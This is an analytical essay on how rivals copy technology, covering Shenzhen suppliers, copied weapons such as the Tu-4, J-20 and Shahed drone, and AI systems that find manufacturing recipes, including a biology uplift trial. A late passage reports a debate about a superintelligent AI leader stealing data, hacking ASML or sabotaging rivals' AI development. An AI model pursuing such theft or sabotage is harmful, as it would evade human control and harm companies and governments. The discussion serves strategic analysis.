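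The necessary companies are close together in Shenzhen. According to KrASIA, a technology news site, 1,260 workshops that make prototypes and 3,480 suppliers for mass production were within a kilometre of one point in the city's electronics district in 2025. KrASIA also reports that ten years earlier, an entrepreneur could find 400 different phone parts in the city in two days, which would have taken at least two months in Silicon Valley.

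A maker of hair dryers told KrASIA that its custom motors cost hundreds of yuan each in 2017. By 2025, after years of work with its suppliers, they cost a tenth as much, and over 95 per cent were good. Growing demand for such motors would have lowered the price anyway, so closeness to suppliers does not explain the whole fall. But in 2017 the company had no finished design that a thief could have used to make motors at the 2025 price.

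Factories are less important for the control models. According to MERICS, Google DeepMind originated the models that turn images and spoken instructions directly into movement, and Chinese teams still look to American research for breakthroughs of this kind. A leader can also send its engineers to the follower's suppliers, as long as both governments allow it. AI could predict faults in simulation, which would reduce the advantage of being near suppliers, though someone would still have to test real gears.

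The drone maker 3D Robotics lost to DJI, a Shenzhen rival with its own factories. 3D Robotics had been the biggest maker of consumer drones in North America, and according to KrASIA it had looked far stronger than DJI, then a start-up. It left the consumer market in 2016, and DJI went on to win more than 70 per cent of the world market. Colin Guinn, a former 3D Robotics executive, said the company had realised how hard it was for a software-centred Silicon Valley firm to compete with a Chinese manufacturer that did everything itself.

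Guinn had an interest in that explanation, because it makes the failure look unavoidable. *Forbes* reported in 2016 that 3D Robotics had also made serious mistakes with its Solo drone. The drone's satellite positioning was faulty, the stabilising mount for its camera arrived late, and the company ordered far more drones than it could sell while DJI was cutting prices. A contract manufacturer in Shenzhen built the Solo, so 3D Robotics had access to the city's suppliers, as DJI did, but it lacked DJI's control over both design and production.

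3D Robotics also published the designs of its autopilots, and Chinese workshops sold cheap copies. DJI won with its own drones and flight software, which it kept closed. The case supports the idea that a company improves its products faster when its designers and factories work together, but DJI did not need 3D Robotics' designs to win.

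## Which weapon designs have been copied and which have not

Governments have more reason than companies to copy a rival's products, and they can use spies, captured examples and much bigger budgets to do it. The Soviet Union copied America's most advanced bomber in about two years, but China took more than thirty years to produce its own version of a British jet engine, even though it had bought the rights and the machinery. How much stolen files would help a country copy an AI-designed weapon depends on whether the weapon is more like the bomber or the engine.

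### Why complex weapons are harder to copy

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, an article by Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) in *International Security*, argues that rising powers gain much less from following other countries' weapons research than they did in 1900, even though spies can now steal far more. Many scholars of international relations have assumed that a rising power has this "advantage of backwardness" because it can use research that others paid for, avoid their mistakes and spend what it saves on catching up.

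Their argument starts with the number of parts in a weapon. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Software grew from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35. Any two parts may interfere with each other, for instance through heat, vibration or radio noise. Three hundred parts make about 45,000 pairs, and 300,000 parts make about 45 billion. As with the steps in a memory-chip recipe, only a minority of the pairs matter, but fixing a problem in one pair can create a problem in another.

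Small errors also do more damage than they used to. In a jet engine, a difference of a tenth of a millimetre can matter. A stealth aircraft, whose shape and surface return very little radar signal, becomes easier to detect if three screws stand an eighth of an inch too high. The Gillis' *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) adds that a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a fighter with only one engine. If that were the chance on each flight, an air force with 300 such fighters, each flying 200 times a year, would average 60 engine failures a year.

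A country needs its own specialised industry before it can use a stolen design. In the First World War, carmakers could build aircraft with the machines and skills they already had, and Rolls-Royce was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting. Gilli and Gilli think such switches between industries have become much harder. In their example, the Soviet Union learned from a spy ring how to make the US Navy's quiet submarine propellers, but its milling machines were not accurate enough.

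The know-how is also spread across whole organisations. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, an early stealth aircraft, but more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a defecting engineer could explain only a small part of it. A country can lose the ability to copy its own work. When the United States needed more of a warhead material called Fogbank, it had few records from the 1980s, and almost all the experts had left. Reproducing the material took ten years and more than $90 million.

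### Dreadnoughts and stealth fighters

Gilli and Gilli test their argument on two rising powers. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that it made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany had been building modern warships for little more than a decade and had limited access to British technology, and the head of its navy had opposed more capable ships because of their cost. Germany still matched the *Dreadnought* within three to five years. The German steelmaker Krupp made six-inch armour about as strong as British eight-inch plate, and by 1910–11 even German companies without foreign partners were building modern turbines. According to the article, 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent of German shells hit their targets at the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

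China had much more help with its stealth fighter, the J-20. In 2007, 2009 and 2011 its hackers took some fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs for American stealth fighters. China also obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999, and Russian experts taught its workers to assemble an older fighter, the Su-27. China started the J-20 programme in the late 1990s and put the fighter into service in 2017. The Gillis judge it inferior to the American F-22 in stealth and engines, and probably in software. They cite an estimate that each J-20 cost $100–120 million, compared with $143 million for an F-22. That is 16 to 30 per cent less, although the article gives the saving as 14 to 20 per cent.

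The J-20 took twenty years to develop and the F-22 took about as long, which suggests that China saved little time, although nobody knows how long the J-20 would have taken without the stolen data. Germany took three to five years and did not work from stolen plans. Its steel and chemical industries were already among the best in the world, so its success may show more about how a country with strong industry catches up than about copying.

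The political scientist Michael Horowitz had earlier warned that closer ties between military and civilian technology could make weapons "lootable", meaning that armed forces could quickly reverse-engineer each other's systems. The term fits a drone made from commercial parts much better than a stealth fighter. Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh replied to the Gillis in *Correspondence: Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (2019), which appeared in the same journal and includes the Gillis' answer.

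### Chinese fighters since 2019

China's position has improved a lot since the article appeared. At the Zhuhai airshow in 2018, three of the four J-20s on display flew with Russian engines. A version with Chinese engines first appeared there in 2021, according to the state newspaper Global Times (Li Hang, *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A, J-20S*, 2026). The upgraded J-20A flew in a rehearsal for the show on 4 December 2026. *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026) describes the J-20 fleet as growing at an impressive pace.

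China presented a second stealth fighter, the J-35A, in 2024. Defence Security Asia's *Stolen Wings?* reports that General David Allvin, then head of the US Air Force, saw a striking resemblance to the F-35. *US F-35 supply-chain leaks aiding and abetting China's rival J-35* (Honrada, 2026) links the aircraft to decades of Chinese espionage and to security failures among the F-35's suppliers. But a similar shape is weak evidence that the engines, sensors or software are similar too.

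Gilli and Gilli were right that theft would not give China an equal of the F-22 quickly or at a small fraction of the cost. Their doubts about particular technologies have proved less accurate. They quoted an anonymous source who said in 2018 that the problems of the WS-15, the J-20's intended engine, had no fundamental solution, but J-20As now seem to be flying with it. China's slow and expensive effort also left it with an industry that can improve its own designs, which is more valuable than one successful copy.

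A copy doesn't have to match the original if there are enough of them. Kazianis (2026), in *China's J-20 And J-35A Stealth Fighters Don't Have To Beat US Military*, applies an equation from 1916 to the two air forces. It gives the strength of a force as

S = qN²,

where q is the fighting quality of each aircraft and N is the number of aircraft. A side outnumbered three to one would need aircraft nine times as good to be equal. The equation assumes that all the aircraft on each side can fight all those on the other at once. Real air forces can't do this, because they have to keep some aircraft in reserve and may lose others on the ground. Still, numbers matter enough that a country with many factories could gain from a mediocre copy.

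### Jet engines

Turbine blades in a modern fighter engine spin in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. Makers keep the blades from failing by using alloys, casting methods and cooling that they have refined over decades. An engineer with a finished engine can measure its blades but can't easily find out how to make thousands of them without defects.

China has had finished engines to study, and in 1976 Rolls-Royce also sold it the rights and machinery to produce one, the Spey fighter engine. According to *Powering Proliferation*, by Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues, the transfer should have taken about ten years, but the line did not produce homegrown engines until 2013. By then the Spey was several generations old. Politics probably explains some of the delay, since Western countries restricted arms sales after 1989, although Rolls-Royce kept exporting Spey parts for a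 time.

Russia later licensed China to build the Su-27 and provided whole assembly lines and advisers who worked inside Chinese factories. China based its own engine, the WS-10, on technology from that aircraft. Gilli and Gilli note that early Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with 400 for the Su-27's. In 2010 China asked to buy a newer Russian engine without the aircraft. Russia refused, and in 2015 China agreed to pay over $2 billion for 24 complete Su-35 fighters that used it, according to Breaking Defense (2023). China would have had less reason to pay so much if it could already copy such an engine.

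Espionage brought China both data and contact with foreign experts. A Chinese intelligence officer, Xu Yanjun, tried to get employees of Western aerospace companies to hand over manufacturing data and speak to Chinese engineers, presumably because the data was not enough. Holderness and colleagues, writing after the WS-15 first flew on a J-20 in 2022, concluded that China had not yet managed to use such stolen information. They reported that Chinese engines lasted at best a quarter as long as Western ones, and that Chinese companies still imported the most complex machine tools they needed.

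China began work on the WS-15 in the late 1990s. In 2023 an official of the state engine company said it was ready for mass production, according to Kadidal and Narayanan's *Chinese WS-15 engine prepared for mass production*. In January 2026 the J-20's manufacturer released pictures of a J-20A that appeared to have WS-15 engines. Army Recognition reported in *China's J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* that the aircraft was still in the yellow primer typical of new production aircraft. Chinese state television puts the engine's thrust at up to 18.5 tonnes, about the same as the F-35's engine, according to EurAsian Times.

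Thrust is easier to achieve than reliability. EurAsian Times also quotes the writer Abraham Abrams, who says the WS-15's turbine blades have been particularly difficult to mass-produce. 19FortyFive argues that the important measures in service are how long engines last, how often they need an overhaul and how much they vary from one to the next, and outsiders have little data on any of these. In December 2026, Jutarnji list's *FOTO Analitičari su ovo dugo čekali* still called the move to the WS-15 and the pace of deliveries the key open question.

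FlightGlobal reported that a GE Aerospace executive told an American audience in September 2025 that Chinese engines were catching up but still inferior. His company makes competing engines, so he is not neutral. Airliners provide better evidence, because regulators certify their engines only after extensive testing. Girishankar (2026), in *Tech Edge*, reports that no certified Chinese commercial jet engine is flying, despite decades of government support.

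### A bomber copied in two years

During the Second World War, three American B-29 bombers landed in Siberia after missions against Japan, and the Soviet Union kept them. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev was already working on a similar bomber. In June 1945 the government dropped his project and ordered an exact copy of the B-29, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Soviet engineers took one B-29 apart and used the other two for reference and flight training. About sixty design bureaus took part, according to The National Interest's *One of America's Most Dangerous Bombers Also Flew for Russia and China*. The Soviet copy, the Tu-4, was flying within two years, and more than 270 were in service by 1950, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber*. CBS News' *Piece By Piece* gives the total built as 850. The prototype was only 340 kilograms, or less than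 1 per cent, heavier than a B-29, according to the history blog Mike's Research (2023).

The Soviet engineers had complete aircraft and a large industry that had just fought a war, but no American drawings and no help from Boeing. Materials still caused problems. American sheet metal was sized in fractions of an inch and Soviet mills worked in millimetres, so every sheet was slightly too thick or too thin, and engineers had to recalculate the structure. Soviet factories also had to produce several alloys they had not made before.

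The order to copy exactly was wasteful in some ways. Tupolev had to fight for permission to use Soviet equipment already in production, even when it was better than the American equivalent. His deputy recalled that engineers needed a senior general's approval to use Soviet parachutes. But exact copying also saved time, because nobody had to work out why the Americans had made each part as they did. Unlike the B-29, the Tu-4 had Soviet engines, so its makers did not have to copy the most demanding component.

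The bomber took two years to copy, which was fast enough for the copy to be useful, but only briefly. By the early 1950s, jet fighters were making propeller-driven bombers easy targets.

### The Shahed drone in Russia and the United States

Iran's Shahed-136 is a small propeller-driven drone that flies hundreds of miles and explodes when it hits its target. It costs $20,000 to $50,000, while the Patriot missiles that defenders sometimes use against it cost about $4 million each, according to Euronews (2026).

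Russia bought almost everything it needed to copy the Shahed 136 drone. Under a $1.75 billion contract for 6,000 drones, its factory in Alabuga, in Tatarstan, received about 600 disassembled drones, parts for almost 1,350 more, training and much of the equipment, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Alabuga's Shahed 136 Warheads* (2024). The factory was to make most of the remaining 4,000 or so itself. 7x7 (2023) reports that the deal also covered training in Iran, equipment lists and descriptions of the production processes.

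Iran and Russia signed the deal in late 2022 or early 2023, according to DroneXL's *Iran's drone blueprint gave Russia a mass-production weapon it could never build* (2026). Alabuga finished the 6,000 drones in roughly two years, about a year before the September 2025 deadline. Ukrainian military intelligence, cited in a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, said the plant was making more than 5,500 a month by 2025. About 90 per cent of production had moved to Russia.

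Iran charged Russia heavily for its help. It first asked for $375,000 per drone and settled for $193,000, about six times earlier estimates of the production cost, according to Defense One (2024). By 2025, Russia's cost had fallen to about $70,000 per drone, according to the Ukrainian estimate. DroneXL puts it at roughly $20,000, but that figure may leave out some costs or refer to a different version. Russia has since developed at least five versions, with improvements in speed, range and destructive power, and it now has a larger factory, a larger supply and a better drone than Iran.

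The United States made its version of the Shahed without Iranian help. SpektreWorks, an Arizona company, reportedly worked from a Shahed that Ukrainian forces had recovered, according to FlightGlobal. It presented its version, called LUCAS, in July 2025 (Parsch 2025, *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*). American forces first used it in combat on 28 February 2026, against Iran. DroneXL (2026) gives the price as $35,000.

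LUCAS is a looser copy of the Shahed than the Tu-4 was of the B-29. SpektreWorks' closely related target drone can carry up to 18 kilograms, according to Army Technology, while the Russian version of the Shahed carries an estimated 40 to 50 kilograms, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia's drone pipeline* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026) reports that Pentagon leaders have called LUCAS indispensable and plan to mass-produce it. This is good evidence that the military finds LUCAS useful, but it doesn't show how often the drone reaches its target.

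In this case, unusually, the country with the more advanced weapons industry copied a design from a poorer country, because the design was cheap enough to use in large numbers.

### What made copying fast or slow

| Copy | What the copier had | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| German battleships | Strong steel and gun industries, limited British technology | 3–5 years | Equal to British ships, better in some respects |
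| Tu-4 bomber | Three B-29s, a large aircraft industry | About 2 years | Nearly the same weight, with Soviet engines |
| Chinese version of the Spey engine | Rights, machinery and a willing seller | About 37 years | Out of date when production began |
| J-20 fighter | Stolen data, F-117 wreckage, Russian training | About 20 years | Inferior to the F-22 in 2019, improved since |
| Russian version of the Shahed | Drones, parts, equipment, training and process documents | About 2 years | Several improved versions |
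| LUCAS drone | A captured Shahed | 7 months from first showing to combat | Smaller payload |

These are famous cases, and less successful attempts may have attracted little attention. The times also measure different things, since it is unclear when SpektreWorks started its copy. But the differences are large enough to suggest which factors matter.

The number of parts matters less than Gilli and Gilli's argument might suggest. The B-29 had many thousands of parts, and the Soviet Union copied it in two years. A submarine propeller is close to being a single part, but Soviet factories couldn't make the American kind even with stolen instructions. The jet engine has delayed China more than the airframe has, though it contains only some of a fighter's parts. With both the propeller and the engine, the copier lacked the precision or materials that one component required. Making many ordinary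 parts mostly takes more workers and organisation, which a determined government can supply.

A weapon is much faster to copy when the copier can buy its parts commercially. Many of the Shahed's parts are inexpensive and widely available, so Russia did not need to create a new industry to make it. Stealth coatings and turbine blades are harder to buy because few civilian products need the same performance, and the few companies that can make them usually need a government's permission to export them.

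How long the product has to last also matters. An engine that needs an overhaul every 30 hours would cripple a fighter squadron, but a drone that flies only once could use it. Makers of expendable weapons can accept wear and failure rates that would be intolerable with a pilot on board. If one drone in ten fails, the user can compensate by launching 11 per cent more.

Finally, copying is easiest when a rough equivalent is good enough, because the copier can change the design. Tupolev used Soviet engines, and SpektreWorks accepted a smaller payload. China had less freedom with the J-20, since a stealth fighter that is slightly too visible or slow may lose to the aircraft it was meant to match.

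### What kind of weapon AI might design

In 2019 Gilli and Gilli thought AI could assist human creativity in design but not replace it. That view now looks dated, because AI agents can turn a list of requirements into a processor layout. The Gillis also expected autonomous weapons to become more complex and so harder to imitate, which may still be right. An AI that can keep track of millions of interactions could design a weapon that no human team would attempt, and a factory might need exceptional precision to make it.

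Better design tools would not remove the need for tests, though. The computer models used for the F/A-18 fighter failed to predict one of its problems, and its manufacturer had to find a solution through extensive tests on the ground and in flight. Models have improved a lot since then, but the follower would still have to test its own copy, because its factories would make different mistakes.

How easily a follower can copy an AI-generated weapon depends largely on what the leader asks the AI for. A country that expects a long war may want weapons that ordinary factories can make from parts already on sale. An AI could search for designs with loose tolerances, few special materials and several possible suppliers for each component, but these qualities would also make the weapon easy to copy. The choice is difficult for a leader with few factories, which has the most need for easily made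 weapons but also the most to lose if a rival with many factories gets the files.

The leader could instead ask for designs that depend on something only it can make. For the United States this might be an advanced jet engine or a chip from the newest processes, and for China a rare-earth magnet. But the leader's output would then depend on the few plants that can make that part. Demanding tighter tolerances than a weapon needs would be worse, since the leader would pay for them on every unit.

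The leader might do better with a mixed design that combines a cheap body many factories can build with one guarded component. LUCAS already has autonomous flight controls, according to DroneXL, and a rival that captured one would find the airframe much easier to copy than well-protected software. As with robots, guarding the software would help only while the follower's own software was clearly worse.

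A follower could also ask its AI to redesign the weapon around the parts it can't make. Tupolev's engineers needed official approval for each Soviet part they used in place of an American one. An AI could propose thousands of substitutions in a day, but test pilots and engineers would still have to find out which were mistakes.

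## Whether AI can supply missing process knowledge

A follower that has a stolen design but lacks the process knowledge to use it might get that knowledge from its own AI. The AI could infer the process from the product and theory, find a process by running experiments on real equipment, or instruct workers who lack the skill. Each method needs different data, and all take some physical work.

| Route | Data the AI needs | What takes physical time |
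|---|---|---|
| Inferring the process | Measurements of the product, published research, a simulator that matches the factory | Making and measuring samples to calibrate the simulator |
| Running experiments | Results from the factory's own machines | Every trial, from hours for a chemical reaction to months for a finished memory wafer |
| Instructing workers | Manuals, expert advice, pictures of the work in progress | Practice and repeated attempts |

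Many combinations of settings can produce the same part, so the follower doesn't have to recover the leader's recipe. Any combination will do if the part works and the yield is acceptable.

### Engineers against algorithms

An early contest between people and algorithms shows why computers have found this work difficult. Staff at Lam Research, an American maker of chip equipment, asked six process engineers and three algorithms to develop a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide (*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023). The contestants chose settings such as pressure, power and temperature, and a simulator that Lam had calibrated with real data returned measurements and a picture of the hole.

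Each recipe cost an imaginary $1,000, and each batch another $1,000, roughly what real tests cost. Whoever met the target at the lowest cost won. A random recipe had about one chance in 33,000 of meeting the target.

The best engineer needed $105,000 to meet the target. To make the same progress, engineers with more than seven years' experience spent about half as much as those with less than one year. The algorithms used *Bayesian optimisation*, which chooses each trial using a statistical model built from the results so far. Each of the three algorithms made 100 attempts, and only 13 of the 300 beat the best engineer. Kanarik and colleagues let one of the losing attempts continue, and it met the target at a cost of $739,000.

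The median cost was much lower, at $52,000, when the expert ran the early trials and narrowed the range of settings before handing over to the best algorithm. The expert had come close to the target quickly but then struggled to meet all the requirements at once, while the algorithm was good at these last adjustments. If the expert handed over too late, the cost rose again.

The algorithms started with no knowledge of physics or chemistry, and they could not make up for this with practice. A chess program can play millions of games against itself, but engineers can usually afford only about a hundred trials of a new etching recipe. Today's language models have learned from textbooks and research papers, so they might take over the expert's part of the work.

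### Recipes that AI has found since 2025

Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, tested this on a simpler task at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Atomic layer deposition builds up a film by exposing a wafer to two gases in turn. If both exposures are long enough, each cycle adds the same thickness, and longer ones only waste time. In Yanguas-Gil's simulated machine, a simple process grew

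G = G₀(1 − e^(−k₁t₁))(1 − e^(−k₂t₂)) / (1 − e^(−(k₁t₁ + k₂t₂)))

per cycle. Here t₁ and t₂ are the lengths of the two exposures, k₁ and k₂ describe how fast the surface reacts with each gas, and G₀ is the most that one cycle can add. In one test k₁ was 5 per second and k₂ was 4, so exposures of 0.2 seconds gave 42 per cent of the full growth and exposures of 1 second gave 98 per cent.

The AI agents did not have the formula and saw only the results of the trials they asked for. Agents using OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 reported success in all but one of 200 runs, after an average of 5 to 26 trials depending on the process. But the agents sometimes stopped too early. When both gases reacted slowly and the first guess was much too short, GPT-5 settled on exposures that gave, on average, only 86 per cent of full growth. Repeated runs of the same task also gave noticeably different answers.

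In *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to choose the settings for an industrial laser that cuts finished wafers into separate chips. The laser passes over each line three times, and 11 settings affect the result. A technician ran the machine and measured the cuts. On wafers with real circuits, a standard recipe damaged the edges along half of the lines. An engineer improved it until it met the quality requirements at 3.01 wafers an hour. The algorithm's best acceptable recipe reached 3.25 wafers an hour, 8 per cent faster, and the chips were about as strong. An engineer then refined that recipe and reached 4.03 wafers an hour.

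The algorithm replaced much of the engineer's skill but saved little or no time. It took about three weeks and used four wafers, while an engineer usually takes two to four weeks and uses two or three wafers. It still relied on experts to decide how to weigh speed against strength and other qualities. Leeftink and colleagues checked each final recipe on only one wafer, which is not enough to show how reliable the recipe would be in production.

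In *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* (2026), Wakabayashi, Ogawa and colleagues at the Japanese company NTT turned an algorithm's results into advice that people could follow. They grew films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor for power electronics. In 66 runs on real equipment, the algorithm reduced a measure of disorder in the film to 182, compared with a previous best of 280 for films made by the same method. The researchers analysed the data and found that the four settings acted mostly independently, except that the best temperature depended on the flow of oxygen. This suggested adjusting the settings one at a time and then fine-tuning temperature and oxygen together. A person who followed that rule reduced the measure to 163, lower than the algorithm's 182.

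So AI can put some process knowledge into words even when nobody had it before.

### Cheap trials and expensive ones

An AI can make up for weak theory by running very many trials, if each one is cheap. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the American company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to lower the cost of making a protein with the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. The laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures in six months, although OpenAI reports more than 36,000. The cost fell to $422 per gram, 40 per cent below the best published result.

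GPT-5 had human help with this. People loaded the materials and changed some of the stock solutions after the robots dispensed them unevenly. Partway through, they also supplied a better DNA template and cell extract.

At Lam's price of $1,000 per recipe, the same number of trials on wafers would cost about $30 million. A government might pay that for one crucial step in making a chip. Doing the same for 600 steps would cost $18 billion in total, and the steps would still have to work together.

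If a wafer spends two and a half months in a memory factory, ten full trials in a row take about two years, however quickly an AI analyses the results. Engineers can shorten this time by measuring unfinished wafers and trying different changes on different wafers at the same time. A country with many production lines can run more trials at once.

More trials are useful only if the AI can detect misleading results. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) describes a Google system that designs molecules and has laboratory robots test them. At one point the system seemed to have found a better molecule, but control tests showed that the molecule did not really recognise its target. The system changed its design rules, and the next round went better. Google still calls it a research prototype, and scientists check its plans and supervise the robots.

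### Working from the product and theory

An AI that could calculate the right settings would need far fewer trials. A finished product helps by showing what to aim for, but Kanarik's contestants had a picture of the hole they were supposed to make, and the best of them still needed more than $100,000 worth of trials.

The theory of chip manufacturing is not good enough to supply the missing process knowledge. Gottscho, Kanarik and colleagues (2024) wrote that engineers had developed virtually all chip manufacturing processes by trial and error, and that neither physics nor data had enabled engineers to design them. They estimated that there were about 10²⁰ possible solutions to search.

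Simulators can replace some trials, but engineers first have to fit them to real measurements. *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (2026) proposes a way to fit simulators of a deep-trench etching method using electron microscope pictures of only a few cut-open wafers. Such pictures are expensive, and samples are scarce. Results can also differ between two chambers of the same kind, so a simulator stolen from the leader might be wrong for the follower's machines.

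Language models can do a lot with a good simulator. A foundry's instructions for correcting the shapes on its masks can run to tens of thousands of lines, because engineers keep adding rules for patterns that print badly. In *VPEvolve*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the manuals, a program for editing the instructions and commercial software that predicts how a pattern will print. The agent had ten trials for each of 20 small layouts and kept notes on what it learned from each trial.

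The agent reduced the largest printing error on one layer of the chip from an average of 18.3 nanometres to 5.4, and on another from 22.1 to 15.7. It made a worthwhile improvement in all 20 cases, while Bayesian optimisation did so in only 30 per cent. This comparison favoured the agent because it could write new rules, while Bayesian optimisation could only adjust existing settings. But the agent also did much better than other language-model agents that could make the same changes. When Li and colleagues stopped it from revising its notes, the error on the first layer fell only to 8.1 nanometres.

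The agent used Qwen3.6-27B, a Chinese open-weight model that ran on four Nvidia processors, so a follower wouldn't need the leader's best AI for this kind of work. But Li and colleagues tested the corrections only in simulation. Their software already contained a model of how the process behaves, and a real factory would have to measure that behavior.

Materials science offers a test of how much AI can do with theory and published research outside the chip industry. *Sustainable Materials Design With Multi‐Modal Artificial Intelligence* describes A-Lab, an automated laboratory whose software used methods from published papers and calculations of which compounds should be stable. In 17 days it made 36 of the 57 materials on its list. This was fast, but the software still had to learn from failed attempts, and the laboratory failed to make the other 21. Making a material in a laboratory is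 also much easier than producing it by the tonne with few defects.

### Instructing people who lack the skill

A follower could also give its workers an AI adviser. The largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, they worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model the steps for making a virus. They had a fully equipped biology laboratory but no written procedures, and had to work out for themselves which materials to use.

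Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three main tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

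There were some signs that AI helped. When the task was to keep cells alive and growing, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people in the AI group completed the step. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times.

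The AI often chose the wrong DNA sequences and chemicals, but it was better at giving step-by-step instructions. Both groups said that YouTube had helped them most, perhaps because movements are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

The models in this trial are now more than a year old, so the result is a poor guide to what current models could do. It also applies less to factories than to laboratories, because cells can die days after an unnoticed mistake, whereas a machinist can usually measure a part within minutes. In a chip factory, though, results may take even longer than in biology.

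The participants also differed from the workforce of a country with many factories. A machinist in country B who has made bearing housings for years doesn't need to learn the trade to make country A's robot. She may lack only one or two facts, and an AI that has them can supply them in a sentence. Collins's laser builders could have saved months if someone had told them that their electrodes did not need precise machining.

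### AI in working factories

Once a process works, AI can help keep it working. *인텔 팹에 들어간 '에이전틱 AI'…이상 감지 30% 단축·750만 달러 절감* (이, 2026) reports that Intel used a group of AI agents for eight months to monitor important equipment in its chip factories. The agents detected signs of trouble 30 per cent faster, and one case alone saved about $7.5 million a year. These figures come from unnamed industry sources, but they describe real factories, whereas many of the experiments above used simulators or laboratories.

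Once a fault is detected, someone still has to open the machine and repair it. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* that Samsung has set up a team to develop robots for its chip factories and will probably begin with routine maintenance. That work still depends heavily on engineers. As long as it does, a follower with good AI but few experienced maintenance staff may know what is wrong with its machines but be slow to fix them.

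### Whether AI could do without ASML

Current AI can find settings for one machine, but AI that far surpasses people might be able to rebuild a whole company's knowledge. Tom Davidson has debated this with Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI. The two also disagree about how fast rivals could copy new products. Their example was ASML, which has a monopoly on EUV machines. They imagined a company that develops superintelligent AI about six months before anyone else and wants ASML's help to build better chip factories.

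Davidson thinks ASML would have a strong bargaining position, because it could wait six months and work with the next company that develops such an AI. He doubts the first company could avoid bargaining by hacking ASML, because ASML already expects attacks and, he says, keeps its knowledge on offline computers and in its employees' heads. The AI company could go directly to ASML's suppliers, but Davidson expects this to take many months, because ASML built up its production with parts those suppliers delivered over many years.

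Kokotajlo thinks a superintelligent AI would find a way around missing process knowledge. It might steal the data, buy ASML, or pay ASML's staff to change employers. It could also offer the suppliers enough money to get them to sell to the AI company. He thinks the company could then build its own machines in less than six months. He also says ASML is close to the hardest case, because most other suppliers have competitors.

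Davidson agreed that a superhumanly persuasive AI or military pressure would weaken ASML's position. He was most impressed by the possibility that the leader could stop everyone else from developing superintelligence for years, perhaps by sabotage, in which case ASML would gain nothing by waiting.

Most of Kokotajlo's methods would take knowledge from people who already have it. These methods may well work, although a government could block a takeover or forbid suppliers to sell. Only his claim about building new machines depends on AI supplying knowledge that the company can't get from ASML, and the evidence on that claim so far favours Davidson. The team in Shenzhen had former ASML engineers and parts from ASML machines, and its prototype was still years from making a working chip. A superintelligent AI would presumably need far fewer experiments, but workers would still have to polish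 mirrors, measure them and correct the errors. To finish in six months, the AI would have to reduce this physical work much more than Leeftink's algorithm did, since that algorithm took about as long as an engineer.

### Which side gains more

AI that rebuilds process knowledge would help the follower use stolen designs, but it would also help a leader with few factories build its own. The follower might benefit sooner because it already has the buildings and machines. Suppose a new plant takes two years to build and another two to reach a good yield, and AI halves the second period for both countries. A follower that can convert an existing plant would then reach a good yield in one year instead of two, while a leader that must build a new one would take three years instead of four.

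On the other hand, the follower's factories are valuable partly because of their own process knowledge. China's hold on rare-earth magnets and its cheap robot parts come partly from years of practice. If AI let American companies gain that knowledge faster, China would still have more factories but would lose some of its advantage in skill. A leader that wanted to catch up in manufacturing might therefore gain more from AI that speeds up this learning than from better product designs.

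Much of the data that would make an AI good at this work is private. In *Wafer-Level Etch Spatial Profiling for Process Monitoring from Time-Series with Time-LLM* (2026), a model used an etching machine's sensor readings to predict the etch depth at 89 points on a wafer, which could save engineers many measurements. A large manufacturer has years of such readings, along with inspection pictures and records of what went wrong. China has the most factories, so its companies may have the most data of this kind.

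But the amount of data is only a rough guide to its value. Records from a washing-machine factory would help little in making advanced chips, and the companies with the most experience of advanced chips are in Taiwan and South Korea. The data in any one country also belongs to many competing companies, though some share it with suppliers. According to TechNews' *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子，三星攜手夥伴發展無人晶圓廠架構* (2026), Samsung has built a system that gives its equipment and parts suppliers live data from its chip processes, and it hopes this will eventually lead to factories without workers. Equipment makers such as Lam also have their own data, some of it from the same kinds of machine their customers use.

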